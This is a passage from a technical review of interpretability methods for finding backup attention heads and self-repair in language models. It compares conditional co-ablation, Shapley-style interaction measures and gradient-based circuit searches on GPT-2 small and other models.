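Preemption is still the easier of the two to find, because a researcher can remove components already known to matter and see which others become important. With overdetermination, the researcher has no such starting point and may need to search over sets of components. In 2024, Mueller knew of no demonstration of strict overdetermination in a large language model. He expected that similar components would usually add to each other's effects, which would leave each one detectable. But he also warned against treating a few missed components as harmless.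 If networks encode some behaviours more redundantly than others, the missed components will be concentrated in those behaviours.

### Self-repair in language models

In 2022, Wang and colleagues removed the three name movers as a group, then measured the direct effect of each remaining head on the logit difference. They labelled eight heads as backups because the heads' effects exceeded a 2% threshold. Only four of the eight behave much like name movers. A head could meet this criterion even if the removal had not increased its effect.

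In 2023, McGrath and colleagues reported that ablating a layer can make later layers compensate. They called this the Hydra effect, though the more general term is self-repair.

Self-repair can occur without a backup component. If an ablation shrinks the residual stream, the normalisation before each later component and before the final output scales up what remains. A head can therefore have a larger effect after an ablation even though it writes the same vector as before. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda identified this rescaling as one contributor to self-repair.

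### Conditional co-ablation

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, turned the search for backups into a score for every head. The researcher first chooses a primary set S, such as the three name movers, and then takes these steps:

1. Run the intact network and record all the output logits.
2. Ablate each candidate head on its own and measure the size of the change in the logits.
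3. Ablate S and record the logits again.
4. Ablate each candidate together with S and measure the size of the further change.
5. Subtract the size in step 2 from the size in step 4.

A head that matters equally with and without S scores zero, however important it is. A high score means the head's effect has grown.

The measure of size covers the whole vocabulary. If vᵢ is the change in the logit of token i, and pᵢ is that token's probability in the clean run, then

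size = Σ pᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)², averaged over prompts,

where v̄ = Σ pᵢvᵢ. This is the variance of the logit changes, weighted by the clean probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities alone and so has size zero, and changes to very improbable tokens count for little. The measure needs no right or wrong answer, but it also ignores whether a head helps or harms.

Scoring n candidates takes 2n + 2 runs per prompt, or 284 for the 141 heads of GPT-2 small outside the primary set. With 48 prompts, Gong and colleagues scored GPT-2 small in about six seconds on one GPU, and the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B in six minutes. The primary set has to come from earlier work, because the method does not find it.

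#### Why scores from the intact network can miss a backup

Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component. Their construction amounts to an output of

q + (1 − q)·b

where q is 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is gone, and b is the backup's activation, which is 1 normally and 0 after ablation. This is the OR function written differently.

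While q is 1, the output is 1 whatever the value of b. Ablating the backup therefore has no effect, and the gradient with respect to b, which is 1 − q, is zero. An unconnected component with an activation of 1 has the same activation, gradient and individual effect as the backup, so any score computed from those three quantities ranks the two equally. But once the primary set is ablated, the output equals b, and ablating the backup as well destroys the behaviour.

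The proof doesn't cover scores based on comparing components with one another or on where a head attends. The results below show that such scores can be used to find backups without removing anything.

#### Why the change sums all the interactions

Suppose S contains A, B and C, and u is the candidate. Then u's conditional effect minus its individual effect equals

I(u,A) + I(u,B) + I(u,C) + I(u,A,B) + I(u,A,C) + I(u,B,C) + I(u,A,B,C).

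The conditional effect is the joint effect of all four components minus the joint effect of S. When both joint effects are expanded into individual effects and interactions, every term without u appears in both and cancels, which leaves u's individual effect and the seven interactions above. For a primary set of k components there are 2ᵏ − 1 such interactions, and the researcher gets their sum without measuring them separately.

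The identity applies to the changes in the logits, before the score converts them to sizes. Interactions with opposite signs can cancel in the sum, and a backup can go undetected if S is too small. For example, if A, B and C all back each other up, B's effect appears only when S includes both A and C.

For the name movers, interactions among three or more components matter little. A version of the score that uses only pairwise interactions recovers the backups almost as well as the full score, although it needs twice as many runs.

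### Recovering the backup name movers

Gong and colleagues set attention heads' outputs to zero on IOI prompts where the intact model's logit difference averages 2.57. The table compares the sum of the individual effects with the joint effect.

| Heads removed | Sum of individual effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

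Removing the backups lowers the logit difference by 0.30 when the name movers are present and by 1.02 when they are gone. The interaction between the two groups, their joint effect minus their separate effects, is therefore 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = +0.72. Removing only one group at a time would have missed this interaction, since each group's joint effect is slightly smaller than the sum of its heads' individual effects. About half of the original logit difference remains after all eleven heads are removed.

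To test the score, Gong and colleagues ranked the 141 candidate heads by it and checked where Wang and colleagues' eight backups fell. They report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup from those eight ranks above a randomly chosen candidate outside those eight, which is 0.5 for random ranking.

| Score | Requires removing the name movers? | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Individual ablation effect | No | 0.603 |
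| Attribution patching with GradDrop | No | 0.665 |
| Ablation effect after the removal | Yes | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | Yes | 0.941 |
| Change in the GradDrop score | Yes | 0.938 |
| Correlation of output size with the name movers' | No | 0.93 |
| Attention from the last position to the right name | No | 0.96 |
| Change in direct effect on the logit difference | Yes | 0.971 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the network before and after the removal. GradDrop, a gradient method designed to handle cancelling paths, does about as well as conditional co-ablation when used for the same comparison. The change in direct effect has an advantage in this test because Wang and colleagues used direct effects to choose the labels.

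The two good scores that need no removal both have limitations. Using attention to the right name requires knowing what a name mover does. The correlation score benefits from all eight backups being in the last three layers. When only heads in those layers are compared, its AUC falls to 0.776, while conditional co-ablation still scores 0.909.

Despite the AUC of 0.941, many heads near the top of the list are not documented backups. Only four of the top eight are, and the top 20 contain six on average. Some of the others may be real backups that Wang and colleagues' threshold excluded, so it is unclear how many are mistakes.

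Gong and colleagues built a second list from the intact network to check that the result did not depend on labels obtained by removing the name movers. They looked for heads that attend to the right name and copy names, but contribute little directly to the answer. Five heads met these criteria, including three from the original list. Conditional co-ablation recovered the five with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for individual ablation.

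#### Removing the wrong three heads

A high score might only identify heads that become more influential whenever the network is damaged. Gong and colleagues therefore examined 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task, and size of the change to the output. The AUC on new prompts averaged about 0.40, below chance, with these as the primary set, and was 0.688 with the S-inhibition heads instead. Adding unrelated heads to the three name movers lowered the AUC gradually, from 0.92 with one extra head to 0.74 with four.

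Normalisation doesn't explain the result either. When Gong and colleagues fixed each normalisation scale at its clean value, the backups kept 81% of their growth. The average growth of the other heads became negative and the AUC rose to 0.983, because rescaling had been adding to the other heads' scores.

### Different measurements find different backups

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues tested the same hand-over by patching the name movers with values from sentences containing three unrelated names. Three of the heads that behave like name movers hardly responded. For L10H6 and L11H9, the effects after patching in the table are the individual effects plus the reported interactions.

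| Head | Effect with name movers intact | Effect after patching them | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| L9H0 | −0.02 | About the same | At most 0.02 in size |
| L10H1 | +0.11 | About the same | At most 0.02 in size |
| L10H10 | +0.11 | About the same | At most 0.02 in size |
| L11H9 | +0.05 | +0.12 | +0.07 |
| L10H6 | +0.18 | +0.28 | +0.10 |
| L10H2 | +0.05 | +0.31 | +0.26 |
| L11H2 | −0.36 | +0.24 | +0.60 |
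| L10H7, a negative name mover | −1.25 | +0.27 | +1.52 |

L10H2 fits the usual idea of a backup, since its effect grows sixfold when the name movers are removed. The name movers are in layers 9 and 10, and a head in layer 9 receives no input from either layer, so removing them cannot change L9H0's output, and L9H0 cannot be a backup in this sense. Removing them could only change how later layers use that output, and in this experiment it hardly did.

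L9H0, L10H1 and L10H10 have a negative INT, which had suggested that they overlap with some other part of the network. Since they barely interact with the name movers as a group, they must overlap mainly with other components.

L10H7, which nobody calls a backup head, has by far the largest interaction. It normally makes the right answer less likely, but when the name movers are patched, it makes the right answer slightly more likely. This change is partly why the network recovers.

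L11H2 also goes from harming to helping. Conditional co-ablation could overlook a head like this, because the size of its effect shrinks even as the effect itself rises by 0.60. (Gong and colleagues measure size across the whole vocabulary, so L11H2's actual score may behave differently.)

These results are hard to compare with the AUC of 0.941, because the experiments differ in at least two ways.

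| | Gong and colleagues | Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement for the removed output | Zero | Value from a matched prompt |
| Output measure | Size of the change over the whole vocabulary | Logit difference between two names |

Gong and colleagues tried three other replacement values: the mean, a value from a random prompt and position, and random noise with a matching mean and spread. The AUC stayed between 0.961 and 0.974. None of these values comes from a matched prompt, so the check doesn't cover the condition in which the three heads failed to respond.

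The output measures also differ. Less than 1% of the size of each documented backup's effect lies along the direction that separates the right name from the wrong one, so a head could score highly while barely affecting the logit difference. But the change in the GradDrop score, which uses the logit difference, also reaches 0.938, so the choice of output measure may not be the main reason for the disagreement.

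Some of the disagreement may also not be real, because an AUC describes a ranking of all 141 heads and can be high even if a few of the eight backups don't grow at all. Settling the matter would require following L9H0, L10H1 and L10H10 individually while changing one setting at a time.

### Holding components fixed

Conditional effects show that the backups matter more once the name movers are removed, but not whether the backups' outputs change or the same outputs have a larger effect. Gong and colleagues tested this by removing the name movers and holding the backups' final-position outputs at their clean values, so that the backups could not respond.

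| State of the backups, with the name movers removed | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| Free to respond | 2.29 |
| Held at their clean outputs | 1.72 |
| Removed | 1.27 |

The backups' response therefore contributes 0.57. Their clean outputs contribute another 0.45, compared with 0.30 in the intact network. Of the +0.72 interaction, 0.57 comes from the heads writing something different and 0.15 from their usual output having a larger effect. This split is approximate because the held runs fix the heads only at the last position. In terms of the rock throwers, most of the hand-over is preemption.

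The eight backups are also only part of it. Gong and colleagues added up what each group of heads writes directly towards the right name and away from the wrong one:

| Group | Intact network | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backups | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.16 |

The other heads make up for slightly more of the loss than the backups do. This agrees with the large change that Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues found for L10H7, although the totals don't show how much each of the 133 heads contributes.

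For the same reason, a large loss from holding heads fixed doesn't identify them as the documented backups. The loss was 0.90 for the top eight heads from conditional co-ablation, 1.97 for the top eight by correlation with the name movers, and 1.36 for GradDrop's top eight, which included none of the documented backups. For eight random heads, the loss was 0.27, but with a standard deviation of 0.37. The test shows that the network relied on the chosen heads' response, which may be new help or reduced harm.

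#### What a component does when nothing may compensate

Comparing the clean run with the run in which the backups are held also shows how much the name movers contribute when these particular heads cannot make up for them. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, removing the name movers lowers the logit difference by 2.57 − 1.72 = 0.85 when the backups are held and by 0.28 when they can respond.

*Slaying the Hydra* defines this kind of effect in general. If S is the set of components to patch and W is a set of later components held at their clean values, the noising effect of S is

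Y(∅) − Y(S, with W held at its clean values).

The denoising version holds W at its corrupted values instead, because the run starts from the corrupted input. In both versions, the held components keep the values they would have had without the intervention.

For the IOI task, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues compared the name movers with their backups. Their method averages over different choices of W, the set of components held fixed, because a researcher rarely knows which ones to hold.

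| Heads patched | Later components free | With later components held |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 0.14 | 1.16 |
| Backup name movers | 0.74 | 0.60 |

When all other components can respond, the backups look about five times as important as the heads they back up. Holding later components fixed reverses the order. Neither order is wrong, because the left column gives the loss that would actually occur and the right column gives the loss when some of the network's responses are blocked.

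Holding later components fixed can remove the effect being measured, because a later component may pass on an earlier one's effect as well as compensate for its loss. The induction head L5H5 has no direct effect, so holding all later heads at their clean values would reduce its effect from 1.08 to zero. W therefore has to include the suspected backups and leave out the heads that pass on the effect.

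The method also can't detect simultaneous overdetermination, where two components each supply enough of a signal all along. Holding one at its clean output keeps that signal in place, so removing the other still makes no difference. Only removing both will show that they matter.

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues found that holding components fixed did not reliably lead to better circuits. They ran their search with none, half or all of the later heads held fixed. By their estimate, holding all of them made the circuits worse on every measure in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen3-1.7B, it made the circuits more specific to the task but worse on the other measures. They suggest that Qwen3 may have many backup heads with several functions, but did not test this.

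### Other circuits and models

No other model has a documented list of backups like GPT-2 small's, so tests on other models need a different standard. In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues measured each head's share of the repair by ablating a primary set, holding that head at its clean output, and recording the further loss. They did this for name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and duplicate-token heads, using three types of prompt for each.

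The ranking by conditional co-ablation correlated positively with the ranking by repair in 11 of the 12 cases, but the average correlation was only 0.12, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.20. The name movers had the highest average, 0.20, and the duplicate-token heads had an average of 0.03. The score contains some information about which heads carry out repairs, but it is a poor guide to their order.

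Gong and colleagues tested eight models outside the GPT-2 family on sequences of random tokens repeated once. In each model, they ablated the four strongest induction heads along with ten more heads, which they chose by conditional co-ablation, by taking the next ten induction heads, or at random. Conditional co-ablation did more damage than random choice in all eight models, from 1.9 times as much in Pythia-160M to 22 times as much in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It did more damage than taking the next ten induction heads in five of the eight.

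GradDrop, which needs no primary set, did slightly better on average, causing 6.9 times the random damage compared with 6.7. Ranking heads by their individual effects did better than conditional co-ablation in three models. In GPT-Neo-1.3B, for example, it caused 8.8 times the random damage, compared with 4.6 for conditional co-ablation.

This comparison measures the joint effect of all 14 heads, so a method can do well by choosing heads that were already important in the intact model. To show that the extra heads are backups, the experiment would also have to measure their joint effect with the induction heads left in place. The interaction is the difference between the extra heads' effects in the two conditions, and it may not be positive even when the total effect is large.

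## Scoring and searching sets when not every combination can be run

A researcher who suspects that certain attention heads compensate for each other can test them in a few runs. Without such a hypothesis, there are far too many joint experiments to try. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs, about 7.7 × 10¹⁴ sets of ten, and about 2.2 × 10⁴³ subsets of all sizes. At a thousand runs per second, testing every set of ten on a single prompt pair would take about 24,000 years. Practical methods run a tiny fraction of these experiments and make assumptions about the rest.

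### What the cheap searches leave out

An imaginary network has five heads. A and B are mutual backups, so patching either one alone has no effect, and patching both has an effect of 1.2. C and D form a chain, so patching either one or both has an effect of 0.6. Patching E has an effect of 0.4. The effects of these three groups add. The task is to find the two heads with the largest joint effect.

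| Search | Heads chosen | Joint effect | Runs to choose 10 of 144 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank heads by individual effect and take the top two | C and D | 0.6 | 144 |
| Greedy: repeatedly add the head that most increases the joint effect | C (or D) and E | 1.0 | 1,395 |
| Try every pair | A and B | 1.2 | 7.7 × 10¹⁴ (every set of ten) |

The ranking counts the chain's effect twice. The greedy search avoids this, because D adds nothing once C is in the set. But it never picks A or B, because neither adds anything unless the other is already in the set.

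Attribution patching, which multiplies the change in each component's output by its gradient in the clean run, takes even less compute. It estimates a set's effect by adding the estimates for its members, so it always estimates interactions as zero. For an AND pair, where the output is a·b and patching changes both values from 1 to 0, each gradient is 1. Both individual estimates are correct, but their sum is 2 and the joint effect is 1. For an OR pair with the same values, where the output is a + b − ab, both gradients are 0, so the method estimates a joint effect of 0 when the true effect is 1.

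Integrated gradients is a common refinement that averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted input and the clean one. If a and b rise from 0 to 1 together, the gradient for each component falls from 1 to 0 in the OR pair and rises from 0 to 1 in the AND pair. The average is ½ in both cases. Each pair's estimates now add up to the correct joint effect, but backups and chains get the same scores.

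### Averaging over contexts

An individual effect describes a component when everything else is intact. Another option is to measure the component's effect in many contexts, meaning with different sets of other components already patched, and average the results. The best-known average is the Shapley value, here applied to components instead of paths. For component i in a pool of n components, it is

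φᵢ = Σ [ |R|! (n − |R| − 1)! / n! ] · [ Y(R) − Y(R ∪ {i}) ], summed over every set R of the other components.

This is the average cost of patching i when all n components are patched one after another in random order. For two mutual backups A and B, there are two contexts for A, each with weight ½:

- with nothing patched, patching A costs 1 − 1 = 0;
- with B patched, patching A costs 1 − 0 = 1.

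So φ_A = ½ · 0 + ½ · 1 = ½, and φ_B is the same, which means each backup gets half of their joint effect.

The Shapley value of component i is its individual effect plus an equal share of each interaction involving i, using the definition given earlier for larger sets. That share is half of a pairwise interaction, a third of a triple interaction, and so on. The values for the whole pool therefore add up to the pool's joint effect. In the five-head network, A and B get 0.6 each, E gets 0.4, and C and D get 0.3 each, so the top two are now the right pair.

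The Shapley value divides a joint effect fairly among components, but it doesn't predict what removing one of them will do. If an AND pair, an OR pair and an additive pair have the same joint effect, each member is assigned half of it in all three cases. Yet removing one member eliminates the whole effect in the AND pair and none of it in the OR pair.

A component's value also falls as the pool includes more backups for it. If the 1.2 in the example were split among ten mutual backups instead of two, each would get 0.12 and they would all rank last.

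The weights are another concern in large pools, because the formula gives every context size the same total weight. With 144 heads, half the weight falls on contexts in which at least 72 heads are already patched. Little of the behaviour may be left by then, and a head's effect in such a network is weak evidence of its role in a working one.

Computing the formula exactly takes a run for every subset. Researchers can instead sample random orders and patch the components cumulatively. One order takes n runs and measures each component's effect in one context, so a hundred orders take a hundred times as many runs as measuring the individual effects.

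### Pair scores and the three-input XOR

The Shapley interaction index applies the same averaging to pairs. It averages a pair's interaction over all contexts, with equal weight for each context size. The result is one number per pair, and people usually read one sign as synergy and the other as redundancy.

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* that such a number can mislead for one function, three-input XOR, which takes three random bits and returns 1 if an odd number of them are 1. They replace unknown bits with random ones and record the average output. This average is ½ as long as at least one bit is unknown, so learning one or two of the bits doesn't change it. Learning the last bit raises or lowers it by ½.

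All the structure is therefore in the three-way interaction. Indices that separate pairwise from higher-order effects give every pair a score of zero. The Shapley interaction index gives every pair +¼ or −¼, because the pair has an interaction of ±½ when the third bit is known and none when it isn't. A reader who saw only the pair scores would wrongly conclude, depending on the index, that nothing interacts or that the bits interact in pairs.

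The proof covers this function, with random inputs and squared loss. Aghilar and colleagues say that it is not a universal impossibility result, but they expect the same problem whenever all the interactions involve three or more inputs. Reporting only pairwise interactions fails here, as it does for the three mutual backups discussed earlier. Reporting the triple interaction as well would solve the problem in this case.

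Their experiments on small networks trained to compute XOR show much larger gaps, with pair indices up to 411 times smaller than the quantities they are compared with. For the Shapley interaction index, the theorem implies a ratio of only 2 on any one input (½ against ¼). The larger ratio may arise because +¼ and −¼ cancel when averaged over inputs, in which case it is due more to the averaging than to the index.

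### Unique, redundant and synergistic parts

Aghilar and colleagues propose reporting three numbers per component, using a method they call Stochastic Hi-Fi. Let C be the set of components left intact while the rest of the pool is ablated, and let G(C) be the improvement from restoring component i as well. Then:

- the unique part is U = the smallest G(C) over all contexts;
- the redundant part is R = G(∅) − U;
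- the synergistic part is S = the largest G(C) − G(∅).

The three add up to the largest improvement the component can make. They are (0, 1, 0) for each member of an OR pair, (0, 0, 1) for an AND pair, and (½, 0, 0) for an additive pair, so they distinguish cases to which the Shapley value gives the same score. Each bit of the XOR gets (0, 0, ½), which shows that the bit needs partners but doesn't identify them.

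The test of the method on IOI ran all 1,024 combinations of ten chosen heads from GPT-2 small, replacing each ablated head's output with its average on sentences with three names. This took about 21 minutes on one CPU. The table shows six of the heads, with the individual noising effects from *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* for comparison.

| Head | U | R | S | G(∅): restored alone | Noising effect |
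|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9, name mover | −0.271 | 0.219 | 0.586 | −0.052 | +0.29 |
| L9H6, name mover | −1.214 | 1.368 | 0.038 | 0.153 | −0.47 |
| L10H0, name mover | −0.245 | 0.010 | 1.018 | −0.235 | +0.38 |
| L4H11, previous-token | −0.041 | 0.021 | 0.461 | −0.020 | +0.45 |
| L5H5, induction | 0.222 | 0.148 | 1.139 | 0.369 | +1.08 |
| L8H6, S-inhibition | 0.320 | 0.147 | 1.348 | 0.467 | +1.21 |

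G(∅) measures the effect of restoring one head while the other nine are missing. The paper wrongly equates this with ordinary single-head patching. Ordinary noising changes one head in an intact network, and ordinary denoising gives a head its clean output, whereas here the restored head computes its output from a damaged residual stream. A name mover has little effect when the S-inhibition heads that steer it are missing. The paper concludes that single-head patching barely detects L9H9, L10H0 and L4H11, but all three have clear effects by the usual noising measure.

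The pair results fit the known circuit better. Synergistic pairs have a negative interaction I in some context, and redundant pairs have a positive one. The strongest average synergy is between the induction head and the S-inhibition heads (0.383, with redundancy 0.003), which agrees with the negative interaction between L5H5 and L8H6. The strongest redundancy, 0.226, is between L5H5 and the duplicate-token head L3H0, which both signal that a name was repeated.

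Aghilar and colleagues also predicted that heads with the same role would be mainly redundant, and report that they are. But in their results for the ten heads, synergy exceeds redundancy among both the name movers (0.272 against 0.165) and the S-inhibition heads (0.200 against 0.039).

When the pool was extended to 26 heads, three of which are not in Wang and colleagues' circuit, redundancy was slightly ahead in both groups. Other values changed more. L5H5's synergistic part rose from 1.139 to 3.016, and L8H6's improvement when restored alone fell from 0.467 to 0.017. A head's values depend on the chosen pool, as Shapley values do.

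Because U and S are extremes, a single unusual context among hundreds can also determine either one, and noise tends to exaggerate both. Sampling contexts instead of running them all may miss the worst one, which can only make the estimate of U too high. For interactions, Aghilar and colleagues reduce noise by using the same replacement values in all four runs. This lowered the variance for all 45 pairs of the ten heads, by a median factor of 886, but slightly raised it for XOR.

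### Searching with partly patched components

For pools of hundreds of heads, researchers turn to gradient-based searches. Yan and colleagues look for the set of at most S components with the largest joint effect. Their method gives each component a weight m, where 0 means untouched, 1 means fully patched, and values in between mix the two:

1. Run the network on the counterfactual prompt and store every component's output.
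2. Run it on the original prompt, replacing each component's output with (1 − m) times what it now computes plus m times its stored output.
3. Calculate the loss 1/(1 + ℓ) + λ₁Σm + λ₂Σm(1 − m), where ℓ is the joint effect.
4. Adjust all the weights by gradient descent and keep them between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat with gradually larger λ₁ and λ₂. Stop when at most S components have a weight above 0.5.

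Partial patching lets gradients detect mutual backups. If A and B form an OR pair with patching weights m_A and m_B, the output is 1 − m_A·m_B, so the gradient for B is proportional to m_A. This gradient is zero while A is untouched, which is why attribution patching misses the pair, but it becomes nonzero as soon as A is partly patched.

The first penalty favours small sets, and the second favours weights near 0 or 1. Together they push a weight down if it is below ½(1 + λ₁/λ₂) and up if it is above. (Differentiating the penalty gives the plus sign in this threshold, though the paper has a minus.) The form 1/(1 + ℓ) keeps the gradients stable, since ℓ can grow without limit.

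In one experiment, Yan and colleagues searched the 384 heads of GPT-2 medium for sets that affect gender bias on the WinoGender dataset. Here ℓ is the relative change in the ratio between the probabilities of a stereotypical continuation and a non-stereotypical one.

| Method | 10% of heads | 20% | 30% | 40% | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,000 random sets | 0.138 | 0.153 | 0.165 | 0.173 | 7.23 |
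| Ranking by individual effect | 0.191 | 0.201 | 0.203 | 0.205 | 2.76 |
| Partial patching | 0.203 | 0.218 | 0.227 | 0.233 | 1.56 |
| Greedy | 0.208 | 0.224 | 0.232 | 0.237 | 357.28 |

The search was 1.76 times faster than the ranking and 229 times faster than the greedy method, which was timed until it reached 40% of the heads. How the search compares with the ranking depends on the model's size. On the same dataset, the search was slower than the ranking on the two smallest models and 8.5 times faster on GPT-2 XL.

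It found almost the same joint effects as the greedy method. The simple ranking also came close, reaching 92% of the greedy result at 10% of the heads and 86% at 40%. Interactions matter in this task, but most of the joint effect comes from heads that also have large effects alone.

Yan and colleagues say that their search beat the ranking for every model and set size, but in their results the ranking did better on WinoGender with 10% of the heads in Llama-3.2-1B, scoring 0.450 to the search's 0.366.

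For MLP neurons, the search's score keeps rising almost exponentially after the ranking's score has levelled off. I would be cautious about these gains, because a ratio of probabilities can become very large simply when its denominator approaches zero. The search may therefore be finding sets that break the model rather than sets that carry the bias.

The result also depends on how finely the researcher divides the network. When the search could choose both attention heads and individual neurons, it selected almost only neurons, which outnumber heads by 24,576 to 384 in GPT-2 medium. To get sets with both kinds, Yan and colleagues had to treat all the neurons in a layer as one component.

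### One ranking for all set sizes

Methods that learn weights like these usually have to be retrained for each set size. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, learn a single ranking for all sizes, so that each smaller set is nested inside the larger ones. Every component has a score s, which starts at zero. Each training step then does the following:

1. Pick a random number k between 1 and n − 1.
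2. Give each component the weight σ(s + c), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function and c is the constant that makes the weights add up to k.
3. Run the clean prompt, keeping that share of each component's own computation and filling in the rest from the corrupted run.
4. Adjust the scores to preserve the original behaviour.

A high weight here means that a component stays intact, the reverse of Yan and colleagues' convention. The training is meant to find components that can sustain the behaviour when everything else is patched.

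Arora and colleagues show that this method extends the gradient methods described above. The gradient at the first step is a centred version of the attribution patching estimate, calculated in a partly patched network. After one step of plain gradient descent, the scores are on average a centred form of integrated gradients. Later steps differ because they start from the sets that earlier steps favoured.

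Matryoshka Attribution leads the circuit-finding track of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, with an average score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. The score is the area under a curve showing how much of the logit difference remains when only the top components are kept, so a circuit that matched the full model at every size would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means the kept components often produce a logit difference several times larger than the full model's. This can happen if the circuit leaves out components that lower the right answer's logit, as the negative name movers do in IOI.

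Arora and colleagues acknowledge that very high values at some circuit sizes can hide poor ones at others, and that the score gives most weight to large circuits. They propose a second measure based on accuracy that gives more weight to small circuits.

### Sampling sets to patch

In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues instead look for components whose removal destroys the behaviour. They define the witness-integrated set effect (WISE) as the average joint effect of patching a randomly drawn set while some later components, the witnesses, stay fixed at their original values.

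To get a score for one component from such draws, they compare sets of the same size:

score of i = average effect of sets that contain i − average effect of sets that don't.

They calculate this difference separately for each set size and average the results, because comparing sets of different sizes would raise the scores of components that happened to be drawn in large sets. A component that does nothing can still score below zero, since it takes a place that a useful component might have filled.

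Each drawn set needs its own run, and every component needs many draws, so this becomes too slow for large models. JuntaLearner, their faster method, learns which sets are worth drawing:

1. Give every head an inclusion score of zero and start with a fairly large set size, such as 20 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads.
2. Draw several sets by adding random noise to the scores and taking the highest.
3. For each set, optionally choose some later heads as witnesses and fix them.
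4. Patch each set on the same prompt pairs and measure its joint noising effect.
5. Raise the scores of heads that increase the joint effect, using a gradient that treats membership as a matter of degree, although the run itself patches each head fully or not at all.
6. Once the leading heads stop changing, or the step limit is reached, move to a smaller size. For GPT-2 small, the sizes are 20, 10, 6, 3 and 1.
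7. Rank the heads by the total of their gradients over the whole run.

Large sets can contain both members of a backup pair, so the pair's joint effect shows up early. The smaller sets then help separate heads that matter from heads that were just drawn alongside them. The final inclusion scores would rank heads poorly because the optimiser rescales each head's updates, which removes most of the information about effect size. Step 7 gives each training step similar weight and limits how much any single step can add to a head's total.

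### How much the set search gains

Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the rankings on five tasks in each of GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They scored the top heads of each ranking in three ways. Kill is the share of the behaviour lost when those heads are patched, faithfulness is the share that remains when all other heads are patched, and net is kill minus the average damage to other tasks. All three scores give extra weight to small circuits. "Worst" is the lowest result among the 15 combinations of model and task.

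| Method | Kill, mean | Faithfulness, mean | Net, mean | Kill, worst | Faithfulness, worst | Net, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| JuntaLearner, default | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Exact single-head effects, signed | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| EAP, signed | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
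| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.42 | −0.03 |
| Exact single-head effects, absolute | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| EAP-IG, signed | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 | −0.03 | 0.07 | −0.10 |
| EAP, absolute | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.31 | −0.07 | 0.15 | −0.11 |
| EAP-IG, absolute | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.24 | −0.11 |

EAP is attribution patching adapted to edges, and EAP-IG adds integrated gradients. "Signed" rankings put the heads that help most at the top, and "absolute" rankings order heads by the size of their effect, whether it helps or harms.

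With its default settings, JuntaLearner scores 0.65, 0.59 and 0.48, almost the same as the 0.64, 0.59 and 0.47 from exact single-head effects. Keeping the sign of those effects helps more, raising the mean kill score from 0.56 to 0.64. Patching a harmful head strengthens the behaviour, which works against the goal, and a ranking that ignores signs puts some of these heads near the top.

The tuned results are better, especially on net. However, they use whichever of 24 to 76 configurations scored best for each task and measure, and the table reports those same scores. The single-head ranking had no comparable choice of settings, so part of the gain may come from this selection.

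A more direct test of joint patching compares training on shrinking sets with training on single heads throughout. Vaidyanathan and colleagues estimated the effect of each setting by fitting a statistical model to their training runs. Shrinking sets did better on all three measures in all three models, but each estimated gain was between 0.4 and 0.9 of its standard deviation, so the evidence for any one model is weak.

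Witnesses add less than the method's name suggests. The default settings for all three models fix no witnesses, so the table's default row shows the effect of sampling sets alone. Fixing all of them helped only in Qwen3, and only with specificity to the task, raising net by 0.7 standard deviations but lowering kill by 1.8 and faithfulness by 2.5. Still, the configurations with the highest net score on each of Qwen3's five tasks all used witnesses, so witnesses may be worth trying when the goal is to disable one task and leave others alone.

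JuntaLearner's clearest advantage is its speed on large models. On the slowest task in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, training took 14 to 16 minutes, while measuring every head separately took 97. Training was 4 to 7 times faster across all the timed runs on that model, but 2 to 8 times slower on the two smaller models. The time needed to measure every head grows with the number of heads, while training time depends on the number of steps, sets and prompts. These times leave out the search for good settings, which took 572 training runs across the three models.

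The choice between JuntaLearner and Matryoshka Attribution depends on what the researcher wants from a circuit. JuntaLearner's default did better on kill in 12 of the 15 cases and on net in 13, but Matryoshka Attribution did better on faithfulness in eight and had the highest worst-case faithfulness of any method. These results follow from training, where JuntaLearner patches the chosen heads and Matryoshka Attribution patches everything else. The kill and net comparisons also favour JuntaLearner somewhat, because its developers introduced both measures and ran Matryoshka Attribution with a recipe published for a different benchmark.

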